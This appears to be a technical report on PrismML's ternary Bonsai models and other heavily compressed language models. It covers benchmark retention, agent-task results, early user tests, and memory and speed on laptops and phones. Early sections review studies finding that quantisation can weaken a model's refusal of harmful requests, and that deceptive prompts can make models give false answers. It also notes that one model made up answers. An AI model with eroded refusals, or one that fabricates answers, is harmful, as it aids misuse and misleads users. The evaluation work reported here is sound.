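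The two studies disagree about Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 23 points with AWQ, while Kaya found no significant change. With GPTQ, Kadadekar found a drop of 21 points, while Kaya found that the model complied slightly less often. The studies used different requests and different compressed files, and Kaya's results suggest that the difference in files alone could affect refusals. Both recommend testing every compressed version directly instead of relying on its general scores.

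Neither study is a good basis for predicting what happened to Bonsai, because both tested post-training quantisation, mostly at 4 bits, and Kaya explicitly excludes quantisation-aware training. Ternary rounding causes much larger errors than 4-bit rounding, but training can then repair some of the damage. The models may have relearned to refuse if PrismML's training text included harmful requests with suitable refusals, but refusals could have weakened further if the text was mostly maths, code and general text. Kaya found no significant change in 4-bit Qwen3-4B, which is mildly reassuring about Qwen3 but is weak evidence about ternary versions of it.

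### Truthfulness and calibration

*Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025), a study of truthfulness, is less directly relevant. It tested quantised models with honest, neutral and deceptive prompts. Deceptive prompts could make the models give false answers, but the models' internal states still distinguished true statements from false ones. Cloe's probe results look like the opposite, as the correct answers had almost disappeared from its last layer. But the tasks were very different, because recognising that a simple statement is true requires much less knowledge than answering specialist exam questions.

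A model can therefore give a false answer because it lost the fact or because something in the prompt misled it. Adding facts to the prompt would help with the first problem but not necessarily the second. Cloe scored 28.3% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, against the original's 26.3%, but both scores are too low to be informative. Malik and colleagues also report that Cloe often made up answers to unanswerable questions.

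There is even less evidence on calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Kadadekar found that changes in confidence across 17 original and quantised versions didn't identify the versions that refused less often, but this doesn't show whether the models became overconfident. For Bonsai, PrismML publishes only the share of correct answers, so users can't tell whether the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

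### Safety testing of Bonsai

No safety evaluation of Bonsai appears to be public. The ternary 8B model's card lists no tests of refusals, truthfulness or other safety behaviour, and PrismML's *Technical references* lists whitepapers and source code but no safety report. The limitations listed on the cards for the 1-bit 8B and ternary 27B models cover topics such as hardware, memory and coding, but not invented facts or harmful requests.

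An outside group could fill much of this gap without knowing how PrismML converted the models. It could give Qwen3 8B and Ternary Bonsai 8B several hundred harmful and harmless requests, along with questions that have no answer, under the same settings. Testing an 8-bit version of Qwen3 8B as well would show how much the results change when compression does almost no damage.

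## Ternary conversion of larger models

Soon after the April release, users asked whether PrismML's method would work on models with more than 8 billion parameters. The company has since converted two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. In its own tests, the converted models keep 95% to 98% of their base models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. Bonsai 2 27B, released in September, did much worse on long autonomous tasks, but a November update recovered most of that loss.

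### The 27B models

PrismML tested each version with a different set of benchmarks. The sizes are for the language model alone, without the part that processes images.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Base model | Size | Tests | Base score | Ternary score | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary Bonsai 27B | 14 July | Qwen3.6 27B | 7.2 GB | 15 | 85.1 | 80.5 | 95% |
| Ternary Bonsai 2 27B | 17 September | Qwen3.8 27B | 5.9 GB | 20 | 85.4 | 83.9 | 98% |
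| Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B | 24 November | Qwen3.8 27B | 5.9 GB | 16 | 84.3 | 82.1 | 97% |

The scores for Bonsai 2.5 are from its model card, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Bonsai 2.5 bringt Coding-Agenten auf den Laptop*, reports them.

The July model was almost as good at maths as its base, scoring 93.4 against 95.3. Its largest drop was on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, from 79.9 to 69.0. On τ²-Bench, which tests using tools to help a simulated customer, it fell from 82.9 to 73.6. PrismML wrote in its announcement that tool calling "stays within a few points of full precision". The average loss in tool calling was 6 points for the ternary model and 14 for the 1-bit version released on the same day. Over all 15 tests, the 1-bit version scored 76.1, or 90% of the base.

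Bonsai 2 came much closer to its base, Qwen3.8 27B. It scored slightly higher than the uncompressed Qwen3.6 27B, at 83.9 against 83.6, because Qwen3.8 is a better model. An ordinary 4-bit version of Qwen3.8 27B keeps 98.7% of the score, according to figures from PrismML's model card that Cornelißen reports, but it takes up 17.6 GB. PrismML called the new model "practically 'lossless'", which is a fair description for most of the 20 tests, but the model lost about 3 points on images and on knowledge and reasoning.

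### Size or a better method

In the April tests, retention rose with model size, from 88% for the 1.7B model to 92% for the 4B and 95% for the 8B. The first 27B model also retained 95%, but on a harder set of tests in July. That set includes all six April tests, and on those six the 27B model averages 83.9 and its base 87.1, according to the scores on PrismML's model card. That is a retention of 96%, so retention still rises with size, but more slowly.

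Even this comparison mixes several changes. The 27B model has a newer base with a different kind of attention, and PrismML let it reason before answering, which it almost certainly didn't do in April. Any of these could change the score by a percentage point.

Bonsai 2 shows how much retention can change while model size stays the same. Thirteen of its tests were also in the July set, but PrismML's announcement gives only an average for each category. The table therefore compares retention in the three categories whose tests are the same in both sets, which contain eight tests in total.

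| Ability | Tests | Retention in July | Retention in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2025, AIME 2026 | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Using tools | BFCL, τ²-Bench | 92.5% | 97.3% |
| Following instructions | IFEval, IFBench | 91.5% | 101.7% |
| All eight | | 95.3% | 99.5% |

Retention rose by about 1 point on the six shared tests between the 8B and 27B models, and by about 4 points on these eight between the July model and the September one, which has the same number of weights. PrismML must have improved its conversion or trained the model for longer, unless Qwen3.8 is easier to compress. One known change is that Bonsai 2 stores its weights in a rotated form, which can make them easier to round.

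The exact percentages warrant some caution. The uncompressed Qwen3.6 27B scored 78.5 in July and 74.5 in September on the same two instruction-following tests, so PrismML must have changed how it ran or marked them. Bonsai 2's 1.4-point lead over its base model on these tests could easily be chance. PrismML also dropped MMMU-Pro and MuSR, on which the July model had lost 11 and 7 points. Without those two tests, the July model's retention would have been 95.5% instead of 94.6%, so dropping them explains only a small part of the improvement.

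The CAT-Q results from Wang and colleagues are better evidence that size itself helps, because the base models came from the same generation and were converted and tested the same way. Qwen3-4B kept 84% of its score, Qwen3-8B kept 86% and Qwen3-32B kept 93%. Without the roughly 35 points expected from guessing, the figures are 66%, 73% and 87%. The larger models most likely lost less because they have more weights. PrismML's method may not benefit from size as much, since a method that loses little has less to gain.

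PrismML's own ternary versions of Qwen3.5 are also suited to such a comparison. The 2B, 4B and 9B models came out on the same day in October, so the differences between them should mostly reflect size. Comparing their retention on the same tests would isolate the effect of size better than comparing the April and July models. It would also show whether the improvement in Bonsai 2 extends to small models, which lost the most in April. But the largest has only 9 billion weights, so the results wouldn't show what happens at 27 billion.

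### Agent tasks

A model works as an agent when it takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and uses the result to choose the next one. A task can take dozens of these steps, and an early mistake can spoil all the later ones.

Suppose a task has 50 steps and any wrong step ruins it. A model that gets 99.6% of its steps right will finish 82% of such tasks, because 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 0.82. A model that gets 99% right will finish only 61%. A short test would hardly detect the difference of 0.6 percentage points per step, but it lowers the completion rate by 21 points.

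In September, PrismML acknowledged that small errors can build up in this way, and said that Bonsai 2 kept much of the base model's performance "in exactly these areas". Its published scores didn't support the second claim. The only tool-use tests in the set were BFCL and τ²-Bench, and none of the coding tests required the model to work through a multi-step project.

PrismML published such tests in November, when it had a better model to show. Bonsai 2 did badly on most of them.

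| Test | Task | Qwen3.8 27B | Bonsai 2 | Bonsai 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real software | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| DeepSWE | Harder software tasks | 30.1 | 0 | 27.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| AppWorld | Operating simulated everyday apps | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
| τ³-Bench | Customer service with tools | 72.8 | 69.1 | 73.9 |
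| BigCodeBench | Short programs that use software libraries | 61.5 | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Competition programming problems | 87.6 | 83.8 | 83.0 |

On the first three tests, which measure coding agents, Bonsai 2 keeps 63% of its base model's score, compared with the 98.2% PrismML had announced. Both figures can be right, because the 20 tests in September mostly asked for a single answer. On SWE-bench Verified, Bonsai 2 and its base score close to the 61% and 82% in the example above, so a small loss of accuracy per step would be enough to explain the gap. This explains the zero on DeepSWE less convincingly, which looks more like the result of a model getting stuck or repeatedly giving commands in the wrong form.

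Bonsai 2.5 keeps 90% on the same three tests. It has the same base model, size and weight format as Bonsai 2, and Cornelißen reports that the two differ in their additional training after conversion. PrismML says it worked on how the model interprets tool results, changes course when a step fails and keeps to its original goal. Noticing mistakes can help an agent finish more tasks even if it makes just as many of them. PrismML also tried to reduce excessive reasoning and repetitive loops.

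The scores fit this account. Bonsai 2.5 scores slightly lower than Bonsai 2 on LiveCodeBench, which needs no tools, but 39 points higher on AppWorld. So the new training seems to have improved how the model works through a task far more than its ability to write code. Since Bonsai 2.5 also has ternary weights, most of Bonsai 2's losses on agent tasks weren't an unavoidable result of using them.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement is recovered ability and how much is new skill. If the training included many agent tasks, it may have taught the model things that Qwen3.8 never learned, which would fit its small lead over the base on τ³-Bench. Retention would then overstate how well the original abilities survived. PrismML could check this by giving the 16-bit model the same training. The source of the ability matters less to someone choosing a model to run on a laptop, though a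 model trained for these tests may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

The agent training may also have reduced general ability. Bonsai 2.5 keeps 97.4% on 16 general tests, slightly less than the 98.2% Bonsai 2 kept on 20, but the test sets differ, so the difference could mean nothing. Bonsai 2.5 is still more than 10 points behind Qwen3.8 on Terminal-Bench.

### What early users found

Early outside tests of Bonsai 2 were informal, and several produced worse results than PrismML had promised. Cornelißen collected them from a Hacker News discussion. One user tried the browser demo, which immediately got stuck in a loop while reasoning in a visibly wrong way. Another suspected that PrismML had picked flattering benchmarks and left out long agent runs, where rounding errors would add up. PrismML's own figures from November show that this user was right about the agent runs.

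Bonsai 2 was also disappointingly slow. Simon Willison, a software developer, gives every new model the same drawing task, which took Bonsai 2 18 minutes and 20 seconds. Someone else ran the same prompt on an older Mac with an M1 Pro chip, and it took 38 minutes at 14.2 tokens per second, or about 32,000 tokens for one drawing. The slow hardware probably accounts for less of that delay than the "excessive thinking" that PrismML later tried to fix.

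The reports on Bonsai 2.5 are mixed. The most useful is from a user who tested both versions on a private set of eight long agent tasks. Both solved five, but Bonsai 2.5 needed 17% fewer steps and 29% less time. This supports PrismML's claim that the new version is more efficient, but not the claim that it succeeds more often. With only eight tasks, though, each one is worth 12.5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real improvement.

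Another user had Bonsai 2.5 build a Tetris clone by itself on a Mac mini with 24 GB of memory. On a MacBook Pro with 32 GB, the model hit its output limit while writing a simple loan calculator, and the result was useless. These are single attempts, often with no details about the file or settings, and several people in the discussion complained about that. Two days after the release, Cornelißen noted that nobody had independently repeated PrismML's benchmarks.

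### Large models from other developers

Syzygy's Mach-1 Small is a heavily compressed version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token. Syzygy reports that Mach-1 Small keeps 95.0% of its base model's performance on 12 tests, compared with 93.6% for Ternary Bonsai 27B. Mach-1 Small did particularly well in competition maths, with 99.5% on the 2026 AIME, and worst on IFBench, with 83.2%.

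The lead over Bonsai depends on whose figures one uses. Bonsai's average retention is also 95.0% when calculated from the scores for the same 12 tests on PrismML's model card. The two companies disagree on nearly every test. On IFBench, for example, Bonsai keeps 77.7% according to Syzygy and 86.0% according to PrismML. Since each developer reports a better result for its own model, one can conclude at most that the two are tied.

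Retention also can't be used to tell which model is better, because the two have different base models. By their own developers' measurements, Mach-1 Small averages 82.2 on the 12 tests and Ternary Bonsai 27B averages 82.8. The MBPP+ scores are probably not comparable, since Syzygy's 16-bit base scored 96.0 on that test and PrismML's scored 83.3. Without MBPP+, Bonsai leads 83.0 to 81.1. Both comparisons use the July version of Bonsai, which PrismML has since replaced.

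Georganas and colleagues examined a CAT-Q version of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion weights, about nine times as many as PrismML's largest. Packing all its weights at 1.75 bits each would shrink it from 470 GB at 16 bits to roughly 51 GB, small enough for a well-equipped desktop computer. They also examined Maple, a ternary reasoning model with 20 billion weights that uses about 1 billion of them for each token. Its developer, deepgrove, also made an earlier model called Bonsai, which is unrelated to PrismML's.

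Ternary storage suits mixture-of-experts models particularly well because it saves memory, which is mainly what limits them. All the weights have to be in memory, since the model may use any of them for the next token, but it fetches only a few each time, so it is fast for its size. With five weights per byte, Maple would take up about 4.1 GB and fetch only about 0.2 GB of that per token.

These models show that developers can produce ternary models at such sizes, but not how good they are. Georganas and colleagues didn't test the accuracy of the models' answers.

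Georganas and colleagues also list the BitCPM-CANN family, whose four models have between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. Its developers trained it in ternary form from scratch, so the models are not evidence about conversion, and they are too small to be evidence about larger models.

### Running a 27B model on a laptop

PrismML measured the July model's total memory use, including the KV cache and other working memory, on texts of different lengths. It estimated these figures for the ordinary 4-bit version of the base model.

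| Length of text | Ternary Bonsai 27B | 4-bit Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 8.4 GB | 19.2 GB |
| 10,000 tokens | 8.7 GB | 19.6 GB |
| 100,000 tokens | 14.7 GB | 25.6 GB |

The totals grow slowly because only 16 of Qwen3.6's 64 layers keep keys and values for every earlier token. The others use linear attention, which condenses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. Storing the cache at 4 bits per number further reduces the total to about 10.1 GB for 100,000 tokens and 12.8 GB for the maximum length of 262,000 tokens. A laptop with 16 GB can therefore hold both the ternary model and a long document.

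The larger model is also slower. On an M4 Pro, it generates 18 tokens per second and reads prompts at 125 tokens per second, compared with 76 and 455 for the ternary 8B model in llama.cpp. At that speed, reading 20,000 tokens of code takes 160 seconds, a long wait for an agent that has to read many files. A newer M5 Pro takes about 51 seconds.

PrismML uses speculative decoding to speed up text generation. A small extra model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass, which lets it fetch its weights once for several tokens instead of once for each. It rejects wrong guesses, so the quality of the answer doesn't change. On an Nvidia H100, this raised the July model's speed from 98 to 132 tokens per second. It didn't help on Apple's chips because checking several tokens at once took too long. Bonsai 2.5 comes with a related technique that makes generation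 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on Nvidia chips, according to PrismML's card.

### Why phones get the 1-bit version

On a 12 GB iPhone, the weights, working memory and KV cache must share the 6 GB available to a model. PrismML puts the working memory at about 1.3 GB, not counting the cache. The 1-bit 27B model takes up 3.9 GB, which leaves about 0.8 GB for the cache. At 64 KiB per token, that is enough for about 12,000 tokens, or nearly 50,000 if the cache uses 4 bits per number.

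The ternary model doesn't fit in the 6 GB available on a 12 GB iPhone. The July file is 7.2 GB. Bonsai 2's denser packing reduces this to 5.9 GB, but that leaves only 0.1 GB for everything else. PrismML lists the iPhone among the devices that can run Bonsai 2.5 without specifying a model, although by its own July figures a 12 GB iPhone has too little memory. A 16 GB iPad is more promising, because if half its memory is also available, the weights and working memory take up 7.2 of the 8 GB.

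The 1-bit 27B model fits into a phone but is less accurate than the ternary version. In July it averaged 76.1, compared with 80.5 for the ternary model, and the gap was largest in tool use, at 8 points. Anyone who wants an agent on a phone might therefore do better with the ternary 9B model from October. It would need only about 2 GB at 1.75 bits per weight, which leaves far more memory for long texts.

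The ternary 8B model should also run faster on a phone than the 1-bit 27B model. An iPhone 17 Pro Max generates 27 tokens per second with the ternary 8B model, whose MLX file is 2.3 GB. If the phone can read the 27B model's weights at the same rate, it will generate about 16 tokens per second and take around two minutes to produce 2,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer.
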